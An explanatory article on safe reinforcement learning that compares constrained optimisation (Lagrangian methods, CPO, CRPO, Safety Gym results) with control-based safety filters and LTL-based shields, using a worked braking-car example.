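# Safe reinforcement learning: control-based methods, formal methods and constrained optimisation compared

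## What safe reinforcement learning asks for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a task by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. Engineers have applied the method to board games, robots, traffic signals, power grids and, more recently, the fine-tuning of language models. The system has to make mistakes to learn from them, and these are harmless in a board game but can injure someone in a car or a hospital.

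Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to limit those errors. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where it is also important to maintain reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Its methods draw on three traditions. Constrained optimisation adds a limit on unsafe events to the training goal. Control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and cruise control, uses a model of the machine to work out which actions keep it safe. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, proves mathematically that a system obeys a stated rule.

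### States, actions, rewards and policies

Most of this work models its problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). In a simple example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped obstacle 60 m ahead. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its controller makes one decision a second.

The state is the information about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here two numbers are enough, the gap to the obstacle and the speed, so the car starts in the state (60 m, 20 m/s). An action is what the controller can choose in a state, here an acceleration between −5 and +2 m/s², held for one second. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. Only one next state is possible on a dry road with perfect brakes, but several are possible on ice. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities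 depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. The reward is a number that scores each step, for instance the metres of progress made in that second.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines a Markov decision process as M = (S, A, P, r, γ), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P the transition probabilities, r the reward, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes early rewards count for more than late ones. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ to the power t, and the sum of these discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, is the return.

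A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network that maps the state to a probability for each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the ways a run could turn out. The learning system normally has no access to the transition function, so it tries actions, often at random at first, and adjusts the network based on the rewards that follow. A car that earns reward for progress will therefore drive into the obstacle, probably many times, before it learns to brake.

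Subtracting a large amount of reward for a crash can fail in several ways, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022). A hand-written reward can overlook some detail, so that training finds a policy that scores well but behaves badly. Even with a correct reward, policies do poorly in states unlike those they met in training. A policy may also learn to act safely but neglect the task, like a car that never moves. These difficulties are the main reason for stating safety separately from reward.

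### Safety after training and safety during training

García and Fernández's "and/or" covers two demands. The weaker is that the trained policy should be safe, and the stronger adds that the system should stay safe while it learns. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, ask for both, since a robot that learns on real hardware can break it. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods that give hard guarantees in both training and operation, and their survey excludes methods that only check a policy after training.

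*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts existing algorithms by when they aim to be safe. One class aims for the required level of safety after convergence, when the policy has stopped changing, and only encourages safety before then. These algorithms usually limit a cost summed over a whole run. The other class tries to guarantee safety from the first step of training, usually with a limit that applies at every step.

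How much the stronger demand matters depends on where the training happens. In a simulator, a crash wastes some computing time. Wachi and colleagues make a similar point about offline reinforcement learning, where the system learns from a fixed set of recorded data without interacting with the real environment, so training poses no physical risk. Neither kind of training shows whether the finished policy is safe on the road. Brunke and colleagues describe the transfer from simulation to real systems as a research area in its own right. If training continues after the transfer, the stronger demand applies again.

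### Three grades of guarantee

Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. Let c be a number that is zero or less when a constraint holds and positive when it fails. For the car, c can be minus the gap.

A hard guarantee requires c ≤ 0 at every step. A probabilistic guarantee requires Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p, with p below 1, and becomes the hard guarantee at p = 1. A soft constraint only encourages safety through the training objective. One version allows c to exceed zero by an amount ε and adds a penalty that grows with ε. Another limits the expected total of c over a whole run, and Brunke and colleagues place this version at the lowest level of safety too.

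A probabilistic guarantee can apply to each step or to a whole sequence of steps. If each step is safe with a probability of 99 per cent and failures at different steps are independent, the chance of getting through a hundred steps without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A designer who cares about the whole drive needs what Wachi and colleagues call a joint chance constraint, which caps the probability that at least one step is unsafe. They report that problems with this constraint are hard to solve directly, and that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

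The three grades differ in what the designer must know beforehand. According to Krasowski and colleagues, methods with soft constraints need no explicit model of the system or its surroundings, because the policy learns safety from experience. As a result, it behaves unsafely during training, especially early on. Probabilistic methods use a probabilistic model, supplied by the designer or estimated from data, and suit cases where nobody can put firm bounds on measurement errors and disturbances. Hard guarantees need a model that covers everything the real system might do, though it can be much simpler than the real system as long as it errs on the side of more uncertainty. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable where no such model exists.

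So a hard guarantee is a theorem about a model. If the proof assumes that a car can brake at 5 m/s², but its worn brakes allow only 4 m/s², the proof doesn't apply to that car.

### Why a limit on the average is different

The most common formulation is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an MDP with one or more costs whose expected totals must not exceed a limit. Suppose a crash costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the limit is 0.01 per drive. A policy that crashes on one drive in a hundred satisfies the constraint, even if all the crashes happen on the same stretch of road. The main objection to CMDPs in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is that they can permit rare but catastrophic failures on individual runs.

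The expected total also adds up costs over the steps within a run, which creates a second gap. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) warns that a small cumulative violation can conceal a dangerous cost at one step when lower costs at other steps offset it. Drug dosing is one of Kushwaha and colleagues' examples of a limit that has to hold at every step. A patient who receives nothing for nine days and ten daily doses on the tenth has received the right dose on average, despite the overdose. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this offsetting by counting only the excess over the limit at each step, though it still tolerates some violations while the system explores.

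Setting a separate limit for each step does not close the first gap if the limit still applies to an expectation. A constraint on the expected cost at step 12 averages over all the runs that reach that step, so a policy can satisfy it even if a few runs are very bad. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that such constraints do not control how the violations are distributed.

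If the cost counts unsafe steps without discounting, a limit on its average can also limit the probability of at least one unsafe step, because that probability never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that a limit on the expected count is a conservative approximation of a joint chance constraint. For example, a limit of 0.01 unsafe steps per drive caps the chance of an unsafe drive at 1 per cent. A limit of 1 or more doesn't restrict that chance, since no probability exceeds 1.

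The other case is a limit of zero. Costs in this setting are never negative, so the expected total can be zero only if unsafe events have probability zero. Oh and colleagues therefore treat their never-fail requirement as a limiting case of the CMDP. But Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) caution in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit of zero or below can ruin the reward in practice. Setting the limit to zero also doesn't ensure that the algorithm respects it. Lagrangian methods, which turn the cost limit into an adjustable penalty, move towards a safe policy, but according to *ProSh* (2025) they give no formal guarantee during training or for the final policy.

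### Safe sets and states from which the car can still stop

Safety at every step requires the designer to declare which states are acceptable. These states form the safe set. For the car, the safe set contains every state in which the gap is zero or more.

The safe set alone is not much use for choosing actions. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 10 m from an obstacle, is in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but it will crash whatever the controller does. More generally, *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) states that a geometric constraint does not guarantee that some available action will prevent a later violation.

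Full braking slows the car by 5 m/s each second, so from 20 m/s it stops after 4 seconds. Its average speed over that time is 10 m/s, so it covers 40 m. From any speed v, the stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), or v²/10. A state is therefore recoverable when the gap is at least v²/10, which is the missing condition. The starting state meets this condition because the gap is 60 m and the car needs 40 m to stop.

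The recoverable states form a control-invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, some available action keeps the system inside it. Under full braking, the gap shrinks by as much as the stopping distance does, so a car that has enough room now still has enough a second later. The recoverable states are also the largest such set within the safe set, because no permitted action stops the car in a shorter distance. Full braking is the backup controller in this example, a fixed controller that brings the system back to a state known to be safe.

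Such a set is harder to find for most real systems. Kim and colleagues say the main difficulty with one popular control method is constructing the set for machines with complicated dynamics and limited actuators. They add that the exact calculation is too slow to run in real time when the state has many dimensions. Designers often use a smaller set that they can compute, which keeps the system safe but also makes it avoid some harmless states.

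### Three ways of correcting an action

A designer who can tell good states from doomed ones can then check actions. Krasowski and colleagues write this check as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the designer's method has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may equal 0 for some safe actions, but it must never equal 1 for an unsafe one. A safety filter is a component between the policy and the system that checks each action in this way and changes it if necessary.

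Suppose the car is in a state where only braking at 3 m/s² or harder is safe, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². Action replacement executes a safe action instead. It can pick one at random or use a backup controller, which here would brake at the full 5 m/s². Action projection executes the safe action nearest to the proposal, which here is braking at 3 m/s². Formally, it minimises dist(a, â) over all actions â with φ(s, â) = 1. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the policy gives "brake", "coast" and "accelerate" probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and only the first two are safe, masking removes the third and rescales the others to 0.4 and 0.6.

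The three corrections have different requirements. Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions, which may not exist if the actions are a list of unrelated options. Masking needs a quick way to find a large part of the safe actions in every state; if the method can verify only one or two, the policy has few actions to explore. Replacement by a backup controller needs the least computation. Krasowski and colleagues call it the only feasible option when time is short and listing the safe actions would take too much computation.

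The corrections also affect learning. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the system tries actions at the edge far more often than those inside it. The designer must also choose which action to record for training. Recording the action the policy proposed suits on-policy algorithms (those that learn only from the current policy's choices), while recording the action the car executed suits algorithms that can also learn from other policies' choices. Other options are to subtract some reward whenever the filter corrects an action, or to record both actions.

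Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect safety filter does not reduce final performance, contrary to what many researchers have assumed about filters. A perfect filter corrects every action that leads out of the largest control-invariant set and leaves all other actions alone. Training with this filter is safe throughout, and the best policy it produces, run with the same filter, achieves as much long-run reward as the best policy that never fails. The theorem assumes that a perfect filter is available, but building one is difficult for most machines.

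### Three families and a claim about them

Control-based methods start from equations of motion and derive a control-invariant set, a backup controller, or a function that measures the distance to danger. Formal methods start from a model of the environment and a rule in a logical language, such as "never enter the junction on red", and compute or prove which actions obey the rule. Constrained optimisation puts the limit into the training objective and sends the policy's actions directly to the machine.

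The boundary between the first two families is blurred because both often produce a safety filter. Krasowski and colleagues' table of provably safe methods lists filters derived from logical rules next to filters derived from control theory, and one entry computes a control-theoretic function from a logical formula. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, count safety filters in general as formal methods. Oh and colleagues instead use "shield" for a filter computed on a simplified model with finitely many states, and "safety filter" for one defined on the original, often continuous, states. In the broader usage, a shield is a kind of safety filter that comes from a formal rule and a model of the environment.

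The boundary with constrained optimisation is sharper and largely concerns external knowledge, which is what the designer must supply beyond the signals the system observes in training. García and Fernández already used the term "external knowledge" in 2015, when they separated methods that change the goal of learning from methods that change how the system explores. In the car example, the designer needs a crash signal and a limit on how many crashes to accept to apply constrained optimisation, but needs to know the strength of the brakes to build the set of recoverable states.

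The claim at issue in comparing the three families of methods is that constrained optimisation dominates in practice because it is easier to use and needs less external knowledge.

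## Constrained policy optimisation on Safety Gym

Constrained optimisation keeps the ordinary training loop of reinforcement learning and changes the quantity that training maximises. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, J_C(π) for its expected total cost and d for the limit. The CMDP then asks for the policy that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

In the earlier braking car example, the limit is 0.01 crashes per drive. A crash ends the drive, so J_C is the probability of a crash. The road is now slippery on some days, and the car has two driving styles. Late braking earns an average reward of 10 but leads to a crash on 8 per cent of drives. Early braking earns an average of 9 and leads to a crash on 0.5 per cent.

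Of the two policies, only early braking meets the limit, but it causes just half of the crashes allowed, so braking late occasionally can earn more. A policy that brakes late with probability p crashes with probability 0.005 + 0.075p, which reaches the limit of 0.01 when p is 1/15, or about 6.7 per cent. This mixture earns 9.07 and is the constrained optimum. Slightly more than half of its crashes happen on drives with late braking.

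### Turning the limit into a price

The standard way to solve such a problem is to move the limit into the objective. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is a number that cannot be negative. The original problem is the same as maximising over π the smallest value that L takes over all λ ≥ 0. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ pushes L as low as one likes, so the policy can't be the maximum. If it respects the limit, the smallest value of L is J_R(π), which occurs at λ = 0 or with the cost exactly at the limit.

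Lagrangian methods swap the order by fixing λ, finding the policy that maximises L, and then looking for the λ that minimises this maximum. For a fixed λ the problem has no constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise L. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

For the car, late braking scores 10 − 0.07λ and early braking scores 9 + 0.005λ. Early braking scores higher when 0.075λ exceeds 1, which happens when λ is above about 13.3. At that value both styles score 9.07, the same as the constrained optimum, so swapping the order of maximisation and minimisation loses nothing. This holds only if the car can mix the two styles. If it had to commit to one, the best it could score within the limit would be 9.

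The example also shows why designers rarely fix the penalty by hand. At a penalty of 13 the best policy crashes on 8 per cent of drives, and at 14 it crashes on 0.5 per cent. No fixed penalty makes the mixture the only best policy, because at 13.3 the two styles and every blend of them score the same. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar jump for a simulated four-legged robot trained to run in a wide circle without leaving a safe zone. With a fixed penalty of 1 the robot violated the safety constraint heavily, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to collect any reward.

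### Updating the policy and the price in turn

Most Lagrangian algorithms therefore adjust the price during training. They run the current policy for a batch of episodes, improve it at the current price, and then update the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a learning rate. The price rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose η is 10, λ starts at 0, and the car always uses whichever braking style scores better at the current λ. Late braking exceeds the limit by 0.07, so each update adds 0.7 to λ. After 20 updates λ is 14, and the car switches to early braking. Early braking is only 0.005 below the limit, so each update now subtracts 0.05. After 14 of these updates λ falls to 13.3, just below the threshold for switching. The car then brakes late for one batch, λ rises back to 14, and the cycle repeats.

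The car brakes late in one batch in fifteen, or 6.7 per cent, so its average over a full cycle exactly matches the constrained optimum. No single policy in the cycle is that optimum, however, and if training stops at the wrong update, the resulting car crashes on 8 per cent of drives. A neural network changes more gradually than this car, which smooths the swings but may not remove them.

If each batch has 1,000 drives, the first 20 batches contain about 1,600 crashes. After that, each cycle of 15,000 drives contains about 150 crashes, 80 of them in the one batch where the car brakes late. The limit holds on average because the algorithm uses the crashes to adjust the penalty for crashing, and it would not raise the penalty if no crashes occurred.

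PPO-Lagrangian is the most common version. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, improves a policy in small steps by clipping the benefit of changing any action's probability. It uses an estimate of each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. PPO-Lagrangian replaces the reward advantage A_R with A_R − λA_C, where A_C is the corresponding figure for cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this a relatively small code change but warns that the method tends to oscillate.

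### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training within the cost limit, not just the final one. Before each update, CPO estimates how much the proposed change would raise the expected cost.

CPO has to estimate the new policy's cost using only data from the old policy. A car that starts braking later, for example, will reach states that the old policy never visited. CPO takes the old policy's cost and adds the cost advantages of the new policy's actions, averaged over the states that the old policy visited. This estimate is reliable only when the two policies are similar.

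CPO therefore allows only small changes to the policy in each update. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and averages it over the visited states. Policies within a divergence δ of the current one form the trust region. The idea comes from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an earlier algorithm without cost constraints. Each CPO update looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those in the trust region whose estimated cost is at most d.

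Even this smaller problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network with thousands of parameters θ. Over a short step, though, reward and cost change almost linearly. Write x for the change in θ, g and b for the gradients of reward and cost, c for the current cost minus the limit, and H for the matrix that describes how the divergence grows. CPO then solves

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

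The solution involves a multiplier, which CPO recalculates from the current gradients at each update, whereas PPO-Lagrangian carries its multiplier over from the last update. CPO then uses a line search to shorten the step if, according to the sampled estimates, it would still break the limit.

When no step within the trust region can get the cost below the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as the trust region permits.

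The car has a single parameter, the probability p of braking late. Suppose p starts at 0.5 and the trust region lets it change by at most 0.1 per update. Meeting the cost limit requires lowering p by 0.43, to 0.067, so CPO first takes four recovery steps, to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The fifth update brings p to 0.067, where it stays. CPO therefore reaches the mixture without cycling around it. In this example the cost is linear in p and the gradients are exact, but neither is true of a real network.

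### Why the guarantee is approximate

Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that provably never breaks the limit, as long as the initial policy respects it. That update subtracts a penalty for every change in the policy, and the penalty is so steep for discount factors near 1 that training would hardly move. CPO drops the penalty and uses the trust region instead. What remains is a worst-case bound on the cost of the next policy:

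J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400 times ε. For the car, even an ε of 0.001 would put the bound above 1.4 crashes per drive, although a drive can have at most one. So the bound shows why small steps help, but in a case like this it doesn't rule out any possible crash rate.

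The practical algorithm adds further errors, including those from the linear approximation and from sampling, since CPO works with measured costs. A policy exactly at the limit of 0.01 will crash about 10 times in 1,000 drives, but 7 or 13 crashes would not be unusual, and the algorithm can't distinguish this chance variation from a real change in risk. Achiam and colleagues included the recovery step because they expected violations.

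"Constrained Policy Optimization" also added a safety margin called cost shaping. A learned model predicted the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time, and CPO limited the sum of the real cost and this prediction. Unlike a plain crash signal, the prediction gave the algorithm some warning before an unsafe event.

Their experiments used a point-shaped robot, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, on the circle task and on a task of collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all of them. A Lagrangian algorithm with equivalent trust-region updates usually ended up within the limit too, but often overshot or overcorrected on the way. With the Lagrangian algorithm, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit on the circle task until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier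 could adjust. Cost shaping almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, although CPO nearly met the limits without it.

### Switching between reward and cost

A third group of algorithms, called primal methods, works on the original problem instead of its Lagrangian version and so uses no multiplier. Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO) checks the estimated cost at each update. If the cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, CRPO takes an ordinary step to improve reward. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce cost. CRPO therefore doesn't need an initial value or learning rate for a multiplier.

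For the car, this means raising p when crashes are below 1 per cent and lowering it when they are above. With steps of 0.05 and no tolerance, p eventually alternates between two values on either side of 0.067. The oscillation remains, but its size now depends on the policy's own step.

Hard switching also ignores one gradient at each step, so a step that improves reward may undo the last step that reduced cost. PCRPO, a later variant that adds projection, uses both gradients near the cost limit. When they conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other.

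Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, warn that alternating between reward and constraints can make network training unstable. Primal methods remove a tuning problem, but like Lagrangian methods they learn about cost by incurring it, and they provide the same grade of safety.

### The Safety Gym study

By 2019 the main evidence for CPO came from a few tasks that its own developers had chosen. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments, was meant as a common test of how well learning systems respect safety constraints while they train. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, described the suite and reported the first comparison on it. Achiam was also the lead author of the CPO paper, so the comparison did not come from a rival group.

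Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which moves in a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target. It has to avoid hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot can't learn one fixed safe route. Each combination of robot and task has two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 constrained environments.

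An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1, whatever the type of contact, and the study set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a training run that met the limit exactly throughout would still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for ten times as long, so its total would be 2.5 million.

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, and included plain PPO and TRPO as baselines that ignore the cost. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that plain PPO scores 1 in each column. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeded the limit, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

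| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO exceeded the limit by more than half as much as an unconstrained algorithm did. The two Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost most of the reward. Ray and colleagues noted that this contradicted the 2017 result. They concluded that approximation errors kept CPO from meeting the constraints in nearly all of these environments, which were harder than those in the earlier tests.

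However, the study left out cost shaping, the learned safety margin that compensated for CPO's errors in the original 2017 paper. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the CPO update alone, but not of the full algorithm. Ray and colleagues also used only three random seeds per environment and tuned the settings by hand, and they cautioned against treating the results as the best each method could do.

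The averages don't show how poorly the constrained methods did with the Doggo robot, which matters more for robotics. Plain PPO and TRPO both taught Doggo to walk and reach its goals, but PPO-Lagrangian earned a normalised return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054. The Lagrangian methods came close to the cost limit because the robot achieved almost nothing. CPO earned a return of 0.552, but its excess cost was 1.065, slightly higher than plain PPO's.

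A later benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), found the same ranking on safety, with Lagrangian methods ahead of those derived from CPO, but the Lagrangian methods had trouble earning reward with robot arms. The 2017 ranking has thus not held up on harder tasks, though the methods that overtook CPO often sacrificed performance for safety.

### What the average conceals

*Saute RL* (2022) shows how bad single episodes can be when an algorithm limits only the average safety cost. In a task where a car drives to a goal, the average cost per episode during training with TRPO-Lagrangian was 16.65, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of at least 51, and the worst hundredth at least 64. For CPO, the three figures were 16.75, 53 and 73.

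PID-Lagrangian, a refined Lagrangian method in the same table, had a lower average cost of 13.72. But its worst 1% of episodes had costs of 83 or more, compared with 68 for an algorithm with no constraint. *Saute RL* proposes a competing method that scored far better in this table, so the paper's choice of task may have favoured that method.

### Oscillation and the tuning of the multiplier

One cause of the swings in the car example is that the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier λ. For a policy with a fixed cost J_C, λ appears only in the term λ(d − J_C), which is smallest at λ = 0 if the cost is below the limit d and at the largest permitted λ if the cost is above it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this all-or-nothing response arises even with exact cost estimates. Small updates slow the response, but they also make the multiplier lag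 behind the policy.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The usual multiplier update adds up past violations, which is integral control, and this tends to overshoot when used alone. A PID controller adds a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. Their multiplier is a weighted sum of all three. When the cost starts to climb, the derivative term can raise the multiplier sooner than the accumulated violations would. They reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time and less sensitivity to settings.

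Others have had less success with the PID version. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between it and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. The most careful evidence comes from *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), who were not promoting a new algorithm. They used four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym, again with a cost limit of 25. For each task, they trained policies with many fixed values of the multiplier, using ten random seeds, and plotted return and cost against the multiplier.

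The best fixed multiplier differed from task to task, and only values close to it gave a high return within the limit. Spoor and colleagues found no general rule for guessing it. Automatic updates matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute the improvement to the very different course that training takes when the multiplier can change. Automatic updates are also easier to use, because the designer doesn't need to know the right multiplier. But the ordinary update oscillated during training, and the PID version reduced the oscillation only when its three weights were carefully tuned. They concluded that PID control moves the stability problem elsewhere instead of solving it.

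*CSPO* (2026) varied two settings of the ordinary update in PPO-Lagrangian, the starting multiplier and the multiplier's learning rate. A high starting multiplier often made the policy overcautious, while a low one led to long periods of violation or to oscillating costs. The learning rate also affected stability. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports the same problem. Both papers present rival methods, which creates an incentive to show PPO-Lagrangian at its worst. Achiam and colleagues, who had the same incentive in 2017, found that a starting multiplier of 1,000 kept the point robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

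*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each state its own multiplier and, because the multipliers respond slowly, adds a penalty factor that grows when violations persist. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replace PID with a more elaborate controller designed to reject disturbances. They report up to 74 per cent fewer violations than earlier Lagrangian methods.

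Yang and colleagues instead penalise the policy before it reaches the limit. Their penalty is a logarithmic barrier, −(1/τ) log(d − J_C), where τ sets how sharply the barrier rises. It is small when the cost is well below the limit and rises steeply close to it. Very near the limit and beyond, the penalty becomes linear so that its gradient stays finite. Applied to the car with τ = 100, the barrier alone would lead to late braking on 5.7 per cent of drives instead of 6.7, and to a crash probability of 0.93 per cent. This would keep the cost slightly below the limit and reduce the reward by 0.01. The full method also rewards informative exploration near the boundary.

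The barrier method was tested on four walking robots in Safety-Gymnasium with a speed limit, and each cost limit was set at half of what an unconstrained policy incurs. Over six seeds, TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost was above the limit for three of the robots, though only just for one of them (467 against 465). The spread across seeds is more informative than these averages. For the simulated cheetah, where the limit was 450, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 515 ± 294 (95 per cent confidence interval), while the barrier method's was 432 ± 16, with a higher return. The barrier method's average cost was under the limit for all four robots.

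Every new method still tries to reduce oscillation, which suggests that it remains a practical problem. But Spoor and colleagues point out that Lagrangian methods are only meant to approach the cost limit over time, and ask whether violations during training are the right thing to minimise. In a simulator, the designer can let the cost oscillate, save the policy at regular intervals and deploy the best one. This approach is unsuitable for training on a physical system, where violations can cause real crashes.

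### What the designer had to supply

For the braking car, PPO-Lagrangian needs a signal that registers a crash, the limit of 0.01, and a starting value and learning rate for the multiplier. CPO needs the same signal and limit, plus the size of the trust region. If the designer wants the margin that cost shaping provides, CPO also needs a model, which it learns from its own data. CRPO needs the same inputs as PPO-Lagrangian, but with a tolerance instead of the multiplier settings. None of the three requires a model of the brakes or a backup controller.

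Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard algorithms that learn without a model or a memory of past data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. In practice, all these algorithms need a simulator, and for a car, someone has to build the brakes and the road into it. The algorithm has no access to this knowledge as equations, but it benefits from it on every simulated drive.

Obtaining the cost signal also takes work. Safety Gym's simulator tracks the position of every vase and hazard, so it can report each contact without error. On a real road, the designer has to decide what counts as an unsafe event and build sensors that detect it. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that a badly designed cost function produces an unsafe policy, just as a badly designed reward does. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do reward functions,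 and that a rule such as not striking a person should carry over between tasks.

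## A shield built from a logical rule

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO learn to avoid crashes by experiencing them during training. A shield is instead built from a rule about what must never happen and a model of how the car moves. Before training, a program uses both to compute a table of the actions permitted in each situation. The shield uses this table at every step, during training and afterwards.

Researchers in formal verification first designed shields for reactive systems, which are programs and circuits that respond continuously to their inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning systems.

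### From a rule to an automaton

The rule is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences of events. Its basic statements, such as "the gap is at least zero", are true or false at each step. LTL combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time: X means "at the next step", G "always", F "eventually" and U "until". The rule for the braking car is

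G(gap ≥ 0),

which means that the gap is never negative.

Rules can also concern the order of events. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the inlet valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. With one step per second, half of the valve rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, if the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for two more steps.

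Alshiekh and colleagues restrict the method to safety properties, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps. "The car eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because a car that is still on the road may arrive later. A car can satisfy G(gap ≥ 0) by staying parked forever, so the reward has to encourage it to drive.

Software translates the formula into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time and enters an error state when the run breaks the rule. The car's rule needs only one ordinary state besides the error state. The valve rule needs more states, because whether the controller may close the valve depends on how long the valve has been open.

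### A simplified model of the car

The automaton detects a crash but doesn't predict one, so the shield also needs an abstraction, a simplified model of the system with finitely many states. The abstraction must include everything the real system can do, and may include more. It needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to safety. For the tank, the designer has to specify that the open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second and that users draw off 0 to 1 litres a second. The model omits the heater's energy use, which the learning system has to learn.

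For the car, suppose the abstraction divides the gap into cells of 10 m and the speed into steps of 5 m/s, and allows two actions, holding speed and braking at 5 m/s². A car in the 60 m cell has a gap of at least 60 m and less than 70 m. If it travels at 20 m/s and brakes for one second, it covers 17.5 m, which leaves a gap of at least 42.5 m and less than 52.5 m. The car could then be in either the 40 m cell or the 50 m cell, so the abstraction has to list both outcomes.

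### The safety game

The next step is to treat the choice between these outcomes as an opponent's move. In a safety game, the system picks an action, and its opponent, the environment, picks one of the outcomes that the abstraction allows. The environment wins if the run ever breaks the rule. A strategy that wins for the system whatever outcomes the environment picks is therefore safe on any road that the abstraction covers.

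Each state of the game combines a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction. The tank's game has 602 states. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can always avoid the error state, whatever the environment does. It plays the same role as the control-invariant set in the exact version of the car example.

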